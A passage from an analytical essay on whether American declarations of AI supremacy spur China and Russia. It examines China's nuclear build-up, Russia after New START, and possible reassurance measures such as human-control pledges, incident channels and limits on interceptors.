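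The threat of sabotage could slow the race, contrary to what critics of race rhetoric usually expect. A government that feared attacks on its data centres might develop AI more cautiously or negotiate a joint slowdown. It might equally put its computers underground and spread each training run across many sites. That would take time and money at first, but it would also make the project harder for outsiders to monitor and therefore to trust.

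### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, disputes that speed is the problem. In her chapter of the same collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when no government knows what its rivals have or what they intend. Like Jervis, she thinks this uncertainty leads states to assume the worst. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and faced crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period before AGI.

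Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might backfire. If two rivals ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends on how long the uncertain period would last without racing. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so racing might shorten the period by a decade or more. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the next chapter that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the period will be short anyway, and racing would shorten it only slightly.

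Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. The three leading American AI companies state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold back some finished models for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. A race between states would add to the pressure to relax safeguards and shorten testing.

Reaching AGI might not end the uncertainty either. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI's abilities are often inaccurate. If the United States built AGI, China would still have to guess what the system could do.

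Kreps argues for fast development, but unlike those who call for supremacy, she assumes enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure "rather than as a secret weapon". She praises Trump's AI Action Plan for supporting open models, which outsiders can inspect, but the same plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Such declarations make openness harder to achieve, because a country has more reason to hide its progress when a rival says it seeks dominance. Kreps accepts that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

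### Does Beijing want AGI as a strategic prize?

A simpler objection to the self-fulfilling argument is that China would develop AI just as quickly even if no American had ever mentioned supremacy. According to Defense One (2018), no major military was likely to limit its pursuit of such a strategic technology. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the contest as a fact, describing a "barely controlled" race between two superpowers with little prospect of an arms control agreement.

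In 2017 the New Generation AI Development Plan, issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That was seven years before the American calls for AGI supremacy, so the plan cannot have been a response to them. But a country can aim to lead in AI without aiming to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing narrowly, as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else, so a country that improves its AI very quickly for other reasons is not racing in their sense.

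Recent Chinese policy mostly fits those other reasons. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end of a race than "AGI" does in English.

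The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its aims than its documents. It has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led drive for AGI would probably need. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that none had been sold. A government desperate to reach AGI first would hardly turn away good chips. Beijing may care more about building a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off, though such an industry could also help it in a longer race.

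Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A Lowy Institute commentary describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models, and Graylin estimated in 2026 that they were only two or three months behind. But they have spent far less. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Graylin stresses that Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other, though he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

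Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That is a reasonable reading of the public record, but the publications supporting it are not all independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the Wire China article and the study behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work. Published plans would also not reveal a secret military programme. Official interest may be growing, since the Communist Party's theory journal was discussing superintelligence by November 2026, though as a danger to everyone.

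If China is not yet racing for AGI, American declarations could do harm by convincing it that AGI is worth racing for. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival has to understand what superintelligence could do before it will fear or pursue it. Every American speech that describes AGI as the key to lasting dominance helps Beijing understand this. Delaney notes that influential people in China tend to be more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism may have kept both countries from racing faster, and progress in the models may weaken it more than any speech.

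There is one small piece of direct evidence that an American declaration affected the debate inside China. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a major AI conference in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy who attended the conference, reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, and the speaker had a reason to blame Washington. But it suggests that a declaration could speed up Chinese AI without any order from Xi Jinping, by weakening the people who want to slow it down.

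### How Washington reads its rivals

The most detailed record of a government responding to another country's declared aims in AI comes from the United States. In September 2017, Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, and American writers on military AI were soon quoting him regularly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz began *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with the remark. By April 2019, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, the same view was commonplace in the world's capitals. The essay warned that this picture of an arms race was mistaken and created risks of its own.

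Putin's statement was about how much the winner of the AI race would gain, so listeners could take it seriously even if they doubted that Russia could win. It applied equally well to China, which had announced its own goal two months earlier. In terms of the trust dilemma, Putin's statement raised the perceived payoff of winning alone, and China's plan lowered American trust that others would hold back.

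American companies and officials quickly used China's plan to support their own arguments. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

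China announced that it meant to lead in AI, and the United States responded by spending more and trying to hold China back. Critics of race rhetoric describe the same sequence with the roles reversed. But China's declaration was only part of the cause. The commission also cited China's resources and progress, AI was improving rapidly, and companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were seeking Pentagon contracts. Horowitz questioned how closely American military investment in AI matched the rhetoric, so some of the early alarm may have produced more talk than spending.

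Katzke and Futerman illustrate how much such readings can matter. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, but would have held back if it had put China's chance at 5%. A Chinese statement that raised the American estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore reverse the decision, even if China had no such project.

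Someone with an interest in the outcome can also attribute the aim of supremacy to a rival. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

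## Do rivals respond to words or to capabilities?

Military planners often say they prepare for what an enemy can do, because its intentions can change quickly. If Chinese and Russian planners follow that rule, American declarations about AI matter little to them. China's nuclear build-up is a good place to check, because if those declarations have led a rival to build more weapons, the effect should be easiest to find there.

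### The build-up came before the declarations

China kept about 200 to 300 warheads for most of the past three decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*. China built conventional missiles rapidly from the late 1990s, so it could probably have built a much larger nuclear force if it had wanted one. Zhang estimates that it had about 290 warheads in 2019.

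In March 2020 China began building silos in three desert fields, 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The Federation of American Scientists and other private groups revealed the fields in 2021. Kristensen and colleagues count another 30 new silos, for liquid-fuelled missiles, in the mountains of central and eastern China.

Estimates of China's warheads rose quickly after that. Popular Science's *A snapshot of the world's nuclear weapons* reported an independent estimate of over 350 for early 2022. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) gives about 500 for January 2024, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives about 600 for January 2025 and 620 for January 2026.

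| Year | Independent estimate | Pentagon estimate | American statements about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 290 | | |
| 2020 | | Low 200s | |
| 2021 | | | A national commission calls for far more Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2022 | Over 350 | Over 400 | |
| 2023 | | Over 500 | |
| 2024 | About 500 | Over 600 | Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the Review Commission |
| 2025 | About 600 | Low 600s | Trump's order on AI dominance and the AI Action Plan |
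| 2026 | About 620 | | Hegseth's memorandum and Trump on "super intelligence" |

According to the independent figures, China has added about 330 warheads since 2019. It had added 210 of them before 2024, the year of the first prominent calls for military supremacy through AGI, and 310 by January 2025, when Trump signed his order. Growth then slowed to about 20 warheads over the next year.

Declarations of AI supremacy therefore did not start the build-up. They could still have affected it since, because a warhead China finished in 2025 reflects decisions made years earlier. The counts are also rough. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was well below the independent figure for 2019, and Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's recent total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

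Faster growth in China's arsenal over the next few years would not settle the matter either. In November 2021 the Pentagon forecast that China could have 700 deliverable warheads by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030, and it still expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China had 620 in January 2026 and would have to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, almost four times as many as it added in 2025. Even that increase would only match a forecast made before the calls for AGI supremacy.

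### Four explanations of the build-up

Zhang thinks China is protecting its ability to retaliate. In his account, China's leaders have always sized their force against whichever country they saw as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building and stopped producing plutonium and enriched uranium for warheads. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then nearly an ally.

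After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's scale to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16, and he expects its final size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, also concluded that China was probably securing its second-strike capability rather than seeking numerical superiority, though it listed the sharp decline in relations as another cause of the buildup.

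Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, gives four reasons to doubt that American weapons were the main cause:

- China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983 or after the United States left the ABM Treaty. American improvements since then have been gradual and fairly predictable.
- Silos are a poor answer to missile defence. Manoeuvring missiles and better decoys would do more for the money.
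- Shortly before the silos came to light, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were arguing that the existing deterrent was still largely credible.
- Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. A government responding to an American threat would have had every reason to say so.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look, and easier to rebut than the other two. Zhang's account explains why China did not react in 1983 or 2002, since Beijing did not see the United States as its main adversary in either year. The point about silos applies only to missile defence, and Zhao accepts that having many silos helps against a disarming first strike.

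Zhao traces the wish to impress Washington to the start of Xi's rule. In December 2012, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word earlier leaders had rarely used for it. In 2016 he called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's "great power status". Beijing still denied its build-up. Zhao argues that denial reduced international pressure and gained time, and that Beijing was confident American intelligence would notice the build-up anyway.

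A possible war over Taiwan gives China another motive for developing its nuclear forces. Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development*, describe a "nuclear shield", a force strong enough to deter the United States from sending conventional forces or using a few smaller nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that roughly 100 of China's warheads are for regional missiles, though the figure is uncertain, and the Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing weapons with much smaller explosions. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, found in Chinese debates an emerging security dilemma in which nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. This account implies that China's leaders would pay more attention to American plans for the Taiwan Strait than to those for AI.

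Bureaucratic momentum could also keep the build-up going. According to Zhao, Xi removed the limits that earlier leaders had placed on the military's nuclear programme, and his support protects the armed forces from outside scrutiny. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN report that missile factories and related sites have grown by 21 million square feet (about two square kilometres) since early 2020. The people who run these sites have reason to want more orders regardless of what Washington does.

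Logan and Saunders tried to separate these explanations. They predicted what forces and policies China would have under each of six theories, then compared the predictions with what China was building. They found strong evidence for the secure second strike, nuclear shield and great-power status theories. Bureaucratic politics had weak support, and the theories that China wanted battlefield nuclear weapons or outright superiority had the least.

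The three successful theories all predict a larger force that is harder to destroy, so outside observers have difficulty telling them apart. American officials have been more suspicious than Logan and Saunders. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes an Air Force general who saw China's expansion as part of a project to "reshape the Indo-Pacific", and Trump's prediction in October 2025 that China would equal the United States in nuclear weapons in five years. None of these explanations depends on American statements about AI, though Zhao's allows that American statements in general could have had an influence.

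### Russia after New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House, the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about whether the US arsenal was large enough given China's buildup.

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that between January 2025 and January 2026 Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,718 to 1,796 and its military stockpile from 4,309 to about 4,400. Both increases came before the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda, who prepare the estimates, attribute the larger stockpile partly to new information about weapons Russia may already have had and partly to new and upgraded launchers.

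Russia has been replacing its Soviet-era missiles for years, and its main difficulty is producing the new ones. The Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. Kristensen and Korda blame Western sanctions, poor industrial performance and the competing demands of the war. In October 2025 Russia tested Burevestnik, its nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres and about 15 hours. Putin had presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defence, so it cannot be a response to recent American plans for AI.

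Russia could be alarmed by American AI but lack the spare factories to build more weapons in response. Its quickest response would be to load more warheads onto missiles it already has, which the New START treaty no longer forbids. But outsiders also no longer get the figures that the two governments declared under the treaty. In March 2026 the US State Department reported no sign of a large-scale increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. There is no comparable public evidence about its long-range missiles since the treaty expired.

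### Three tests

If words mattered in their own right, governments would cite speeches in their internal papers, change their behaviour when a rival's rhetoric changed but its forces did not, and respond differently to different speakers. The table compares these predictions with those of the other explanations, using China as the example.

| Explanation | What internal papers would cite | If American rhetoric changed but forces did not | Whose words would count |
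|---|---|---|---|
| Declared American aims | Speeches and strategy documents | China would build faster or slower | Anyone China takes to speak for the state |
| Threats to China's second strike | Interceptors, sensors and accurate missiles | No change | Only people whose orders produce weapons |
| A Taiwan war | American plans and forces for intervening | No change, unless the rhetoric was about Taiwan | People who would decide whether to intervene |
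| Status and political pressure | American hostility and the size of other arsenals | Some change | American leaders above all |
| Bureaucratic momentum | Budgets and the missions of each service | No change | Nobody |

The internal papers of China's leaders are secret, but some reports of them have come out. Zhao describes a 2020 warning from the Ministry of State Security that China faced its worst international environment since 1989 and should prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. He also repeats a remark from a source close to Xi, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, that an inferior nuclear capability "could only lead to growing U.S. pressure on China". These reports are about hostility and pressure, and don't mention any particular speech or interceptor.

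Chinese military researchers, by contrast, write about sensors and faster decisions. This difference resembles the one Yarhi-Milo found between Western leaders and their intelligence services, and it gives some support to the political explanation for Xi and the second-strike explanation for his planners. The closest Zhao's account comes to AI is the tightening of American export controls, an action that Beijing saw as an attempt to deny China's right to develop.

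Cases in which only rhetoric changed are harder to find. In the autumn of 2020, the Communist Party's plans called for building "high-level strategic deterrent" systems. In March 2021, Xi told the armed forces to "accelerate" that work. Zhao attributes the new word to the rapid worsening of relations between those dates. But by March 2021 the United States had also left a treaty on medium-range missiles, in 2019, and shot down a simulated intercontinental missile, in November 2020, and China had been digging its silos for a year.

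The evidence is clearer in the reverse case, when American weapons plans changed but relations stayed fairly good. China let two large changes in American missile defence policy pass without a surge, as Zhao notes in his first reason. This is evidence against the idea that governments look only at capabilities. The Soviet case supports that idea, since Soviet precautions continued after Reagan softened his tone in 1984.

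The best comparison for the third test is between two statements by Trump. China and Russia jointly condemned his January 2025 order for Golden Dome, but neither made a comparable public protest when he said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". He had the same authority both times, but only the first statement directed the Pentagon to build something. This suggests that rivals respond more to capabilities than to words. However, the statements also differed in subject, since a missile shield directly affects a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, while winning at AI could refer to commercial success.

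A funded executive order is a sign of weapons to come, so it would alarm even a planner who cared only about weapons. So when China and Russia objected to Golden Dome before they had seen a design, they weren't necessarily reacting to the words themselves. It would be a clearer test if a US president stopped talking about dominance but kept every military AI programme. If China then built more slowly or kept fewer missiles ready, the change in language would be the likely cause.

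### The case for declaring superiority

Some American strategists think the country should be more open about wanting to stay ahead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that weapons are dangerous because of the political aims of the governments that hold them. In their view, China wants to remake the world order and would cheat on any AI agreement, so restraint would only help it catch up. They criticise Trump's AI Action Plan for mentioning China only twice and leaving out China's political goals. They want the United States to move as fast as possible on AI to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", meaning better technology and the ability to prevail at every level of a war as it grows more violent.

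Some writers point to the 1930s, when the democracies failed to arm in time even though Hitler was open about his aims. The example supports preparing early. It also implies that a government should believe a rival that announces ambitious aims, and Beijing can apply that rule to the United States.

Some of the best evidence that a show of strength can deter comes from Chinese observers. Zhao reports that Chinese experts think Russia's new weapons and assertive nuclear posture made Washington more cautious, and that other countries became more accommodating once China displayed its power. If they are right about Washington, American strength might also make Beijing more cautious.

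According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao thinks China's nuclear build-up came largely from its leaders' belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that its broader aim was to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". The Chinese nuclear scholar Li Bin has long argued that a belief in nuclear superiority makes Washington more aggressive. An American official who declares superiority therefore displays the confidence that China is trying to reduce.

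Supporters of strength can also cite Reagan, who built up American forces and then signed a treaty with Gorbachev in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missiles. But his record is better evidence for having strong forces than for boasting about them, because he had spent more than three years before the treaty speaking more gently while the military programmes continued.

A declaration might instead be meant for allies. Denis Healey joked that reassuring the Europeans took far more than deterring the Russians, which suggests that allies need to hear such promises more than rivals do. Recent evidence that declarations reassure allies is thin. In March 2026, after more than a year of American talk about dominance, President Emmanuel Macron of France announced that his country would enlarge its own arsenal to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House. Britain,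 by contrast, plans to buy 12 American aircraft to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement. Neither decision was about AI. European governments probably doubt America's willingness to fight for them more than its technology, and a lead in AI would not remove that doubt.

The budget argument has stronger evidence. The Pentagon's AI request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, after a national commission warned about China's plans. SIPRI (2026) reports that American supporters of a larger nuclear force now cite China's new deployments. In both cases, though, the people asking for money pointed to what China was doing, and they could have made the same request without promising American dominance.

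Most of what Dodge and Hochberg propose doesn't depend on declarations either. They would restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people, and they write that the right answer to talk of AI arms control is not "counter-rhetoric in the same register". A government could follow that advice while saying very little. The restrictions would still alarm China, but China would have one less reason to think Washington meant to use its lead to disarm it.

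### Words as a guide to ambiguous capabilities

Words may also matter because rivals use them to judge what an ambiguous weapon is for. Zhang and Zhao disagree about the main cause of the build-up, but both say that China's worry about American forces depends on what it thinks the United States wants. Britain's view of American intentions also explains why it is calm about American submarine tracking.

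A Chinese planner therefore has to estimate both how likely it is that the United States could disarm China and how likely it is that it would try. The overall danger is the product of the two estimates. If a declaration raises the second from 20% to 27%, as in the earlier example about judging whether a speaker is expansionist, and the first stays the same, the overall danger rises by the same proportion.

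| Chance that the United States could disarm China | Danger before the declaration | Danger after it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.54% | 0.14 percentage points |
| 50% | 10% | 13.5% | 3.5 percentage points |

The figures are invented, but they show how a declaration could have had little effect so far and still have a large one later. The same words do 25 times as much harm when a disarming strike seems to have an even chance as when it seems nearly impossible. The calculation probably understates the effect of a statement like Aschenbrenner's, because such a statement might lead a planner to raise both estimates.

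An official's words about one subject can also change how a rival interprets another. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in a war between great powers. The remark, which Perry World House quotes in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, was not about AI. But if a Chinese planner then learned of an American AI system that can find missile launchers, Colby's remark would affect how the planner interpreted it. The system might be used to warn of an attack or to guide a nuclear strike on a few launchers, and the remark would make the second use easier to believe.

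The view that rivals respond to both words and capabilities is hard to disprove, because almost any Chinese decision fits some combination of American words and American weapons. It can also overstate the effect of words. Beijing changed its mind about the United States as China grew richer, Barack Obama shifted American attention towards Asia, and the two countries clashed over trade, human rights and the South China Sea. Speeches were one of many signs of that change.

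Many people in China may also have made up their minds about American intentions. Zhao quotes Wang Jisi, a foreign policy scholar at Peking University, who says most Chinese think nothing will change Washington's "arrogant, aggressive approach" until China is the stronger country. Someone who believes that will learn little from another promise of American dominance. American statements could still matter more on AGI than on missile defence. Chinese planners can judge what American interceptors are for from decades of tests, budgets and deployments, but they have no such record for superintelligence because nobody has built it.

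## What could a leading state say or do to reassure its rivals?

An American government that wanted to reassure China and Russia would have no record of using superintelligence to point to, so it would have to give them other evidence of its intentions. It could change what it says, promise not to use AI in certain ways, accept limits on sensors and interceptors, or share the AI itself. The easiest of these steps are weak evidence of good intentions because a government planning to disarm its rivals could take them too.

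### Saying less about winning

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that governments should be careful what they say about racing to advanced AI or being first to build a "wonder weapon". She called this a "no-regrets" move, worth making however fast AI advances. Officials would give up very little, since they can ask Congress for money without promising that the winner will dominate.

Anyone can check whether officials have stopped boasting, but it is harder to know what their silence means. In the earlier example, 90% of expansionist governments and 60% of security-seeking ones declared a goal of supremacy. Of 100 governments, 20 were expansionist, and 2 of those would stay silent, along with 32 of the 80 security-seekers. Silence would therefore lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a government is expansionist from 20% to about 6%. Once expansionists realised this, however, they would stay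 silent too, which would make silence less reassuring. Rivals would also remember if a government had already talked of dominance for two years. The main benefit of restraint is that it would avoid adding to their alarm.

Washington has not shown much of this restraint. In an interview on 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with China on military AI. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

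### Keeping people in control

Most of what the United States and China have agreed on concerns human control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), although neither leader gave anything up. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that each government favoured the restraint for its own reasons. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

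The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, that a person would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. This policy is broader than the 2024 joint statement, which covers only the decision itself. If an AI system were used to warn a president of an attack, the American policy would require a person to be involved in the warning, but the joint statement would not. Congress also called for a human in the loop when it passed the defence act for 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

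FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a discussion in which participants noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements about human control but had not agreed on what it means in practice. Jiang Tianjiao, who wrote with Ding Yi about the risk of an American first strike, wants a shared definition. He told his American counterparts that without one, both countries could use the same language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

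Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

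The November meeting in Shenzhen went further. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He did not define "major", and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). When Putin joined them, the three leaders produced only general language on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

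All these statements are about machines acting without people. The Chinese researchers whom Chris Buckley read were more worried about American commanders using AI to find China's missiles and then ordering a strike themselves. Humans would fully control such an attack, so the United States could keep all these promises and still threaten China's deterrent.

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued a declaration in Rome urging governments to avoid the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association supports the appeal and proposes more specific steps, including a formal and preferably binding commitment by the nuclear powers to human control, and "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A rival could hardly inspect a firebreak,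 because no government would let foreigners examine its nuclear command software.

### A channel for accidents

An incident channel would let one government tell the other that an AI system had malfunctioned or exceeded its orders. CNAS gives the example of one country's autonomous drone ship colliding with the other's. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes such channels as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to reduce misunderstanding. They have no means of verification or enforcement, and they would not slow American AI or change the balance of power.

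The channel is useful only if someone answers. After the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. Chinese officials also declined American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

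That is far too slow for an AI intrusion into a nuclear command network, which might leave leaders only minutes to respond. The channel could still help with slower incidents, such as a collision at sea or an AI agent that has spread through civilian computers. It might also work better if the right people had already met. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch led the talks into politics and trade.

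### Accepting that a rival can retaliate

A president could say publicly that the United States accepts mutual vulnerability with China and will not use AI to escape it. This would directly address the fear of a disarming strike. It would also meet the principle, found in the Chinese writings that CNA surveyed, that the stronger side must not undermine the weaker side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

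It would be difficult for the United States to promise China that it won't pursue damage limitation, because damage limitation has long been American policy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They also argue that a rival will take American threats to escalate more seriously if it thinks the United States could limit the damage. Allies such as Japan rely on those threats, so they might see such a promise as weakening the American commitment to defend them.

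Chinese analysts would compare a reassuring statement from the US president with the Pentagon's budget. They would also note that Trump's Golden Dome order calls for protection against "peer" adversaries and that the next president could withdraw the statement. Kimball makes the more specific proposal that the nuclear powers agree their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. A rival could check that promise, at least in part, by looking for changes in targeting doctrine and in how quickly forces can launch.

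A U.S. president could say that American leadership in AI is not aimed at any country's nuclear deterrent. Trump has said nothing that contradicts this. But Chinese planners would have good reason to doubt the assurance unless the Pentagon stopped using AI to find Chinese launchers.

### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

The US-China expert dialogue, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, came close to this idea in September 2026. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), the American participant Melanie Sisson and Jiang each proposed limits. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wanted to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wanted to prohibit AI from attacking those systems autonomously. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

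Both proposals would still allow a commander to order such an attack. A more reassuring pledge would rule out the attack, whoever ordered it. The United States would have its own reason to want this, because its ability to retaliate also depends on orders reaching its forces.

A rival would struggle to verify the pledge because an intruder who is only reading messages can look much like one preparing to block them. Intelligence agencies also have a strong motive to keep watching a rival's nuclear communications, because these might give warning of an attack. Jiang (2026) points out that satellites now link space and cyberspace so closely that an attack on a satellite or ground station could compromise nuclear command. An attack meant to disrupt ordinary military communications might therefore break the pledge by accident.

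Jiang writes that experts from both countries raised this danger years ago without affecting policy, and that trust over cybersecurity is very low. CNAS cites China's poor compliance with a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. The pledge would still make the meaning of any discovered intrusion clearer. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, likewise argues for red lines that both countries recognise. Lalwani recommends that governments search their own nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit. This would help even if the other side broke its pledge.

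### Limits on tracking missiles and submarines

A promise not to track missile trucks and submarines would address the danger that Chinese specialists describe in most detail. But satellites that can find launchers are also used to monitor armies and ships. Governments have also used satellites to check arms control treaties since the 1970s, and a country that kept this promise could not count a rival's launchers.

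A treaty could limit the number of satellites instead. If satellites pass every 24 minutes, as Lieber and Press assumed, a truck that can drive 16 kilometres between passes could be anywhere in an area of about 800 square kilometres. With half as many satellites, the gap would be 48 minutes and the area about 3,200 square kilometres. China could check the number of satellites for itself. But if an AI learned enough about the crews' habits to rule out three-quarters of that area, the United States would again have only about 800 square kilometres to search, without launching any more satellites.

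Limits on where the United States places sensors for tracking submarines would be easier to check. Winter-Levy said that Chinese and Russian submarines generally operate near home, and that an American network covering all the oceans would need sensors in contested waters. The United States could promise to keep its sensors away from a rival's coast. China could check this by searching its own coastal waters, although it would still worry about underwater drones arriving in a crisis.

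### Limits on interceptors

A limit on interceptors would be much easier to verify than one on software. The ABM Treaty limited them for three decades, but the American withdrawal from it gives China and Russia reason to doubt that a new limit would last.

Suppose a new treaty allowed the United States 100 interceptors, the number the ABM Treaty allowed at one site. It could still more than double its present force of 44. In the earlier example, 32 of China's silo missiles survived an American strike, each with one warhead. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 25, and at least seven would land.

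Better software could undermine this limit. If AI raised each interceptor's chance of a hit from 55% to 90%, firing two at each warhead would let only 1% of warheads through, whereas firing four of today's lets 4% through. The United States could fire two at each of the 32 warheads and have 36 interceptors left. The limit would be the same, but these silo missiles would no longer give China much assurance. Decoys would help China, and the two governments could agree to review the limit as interceptors improved.

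Washington is moving away from reassurance. Perry World House cites Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, as an example of nuclear powers investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. If the United States limited its missile defenses to reassure rivals, it would also have to accept a smaller margin against North Korea than it could otherwise build.

### Sharing or jointly supervising advanced AI

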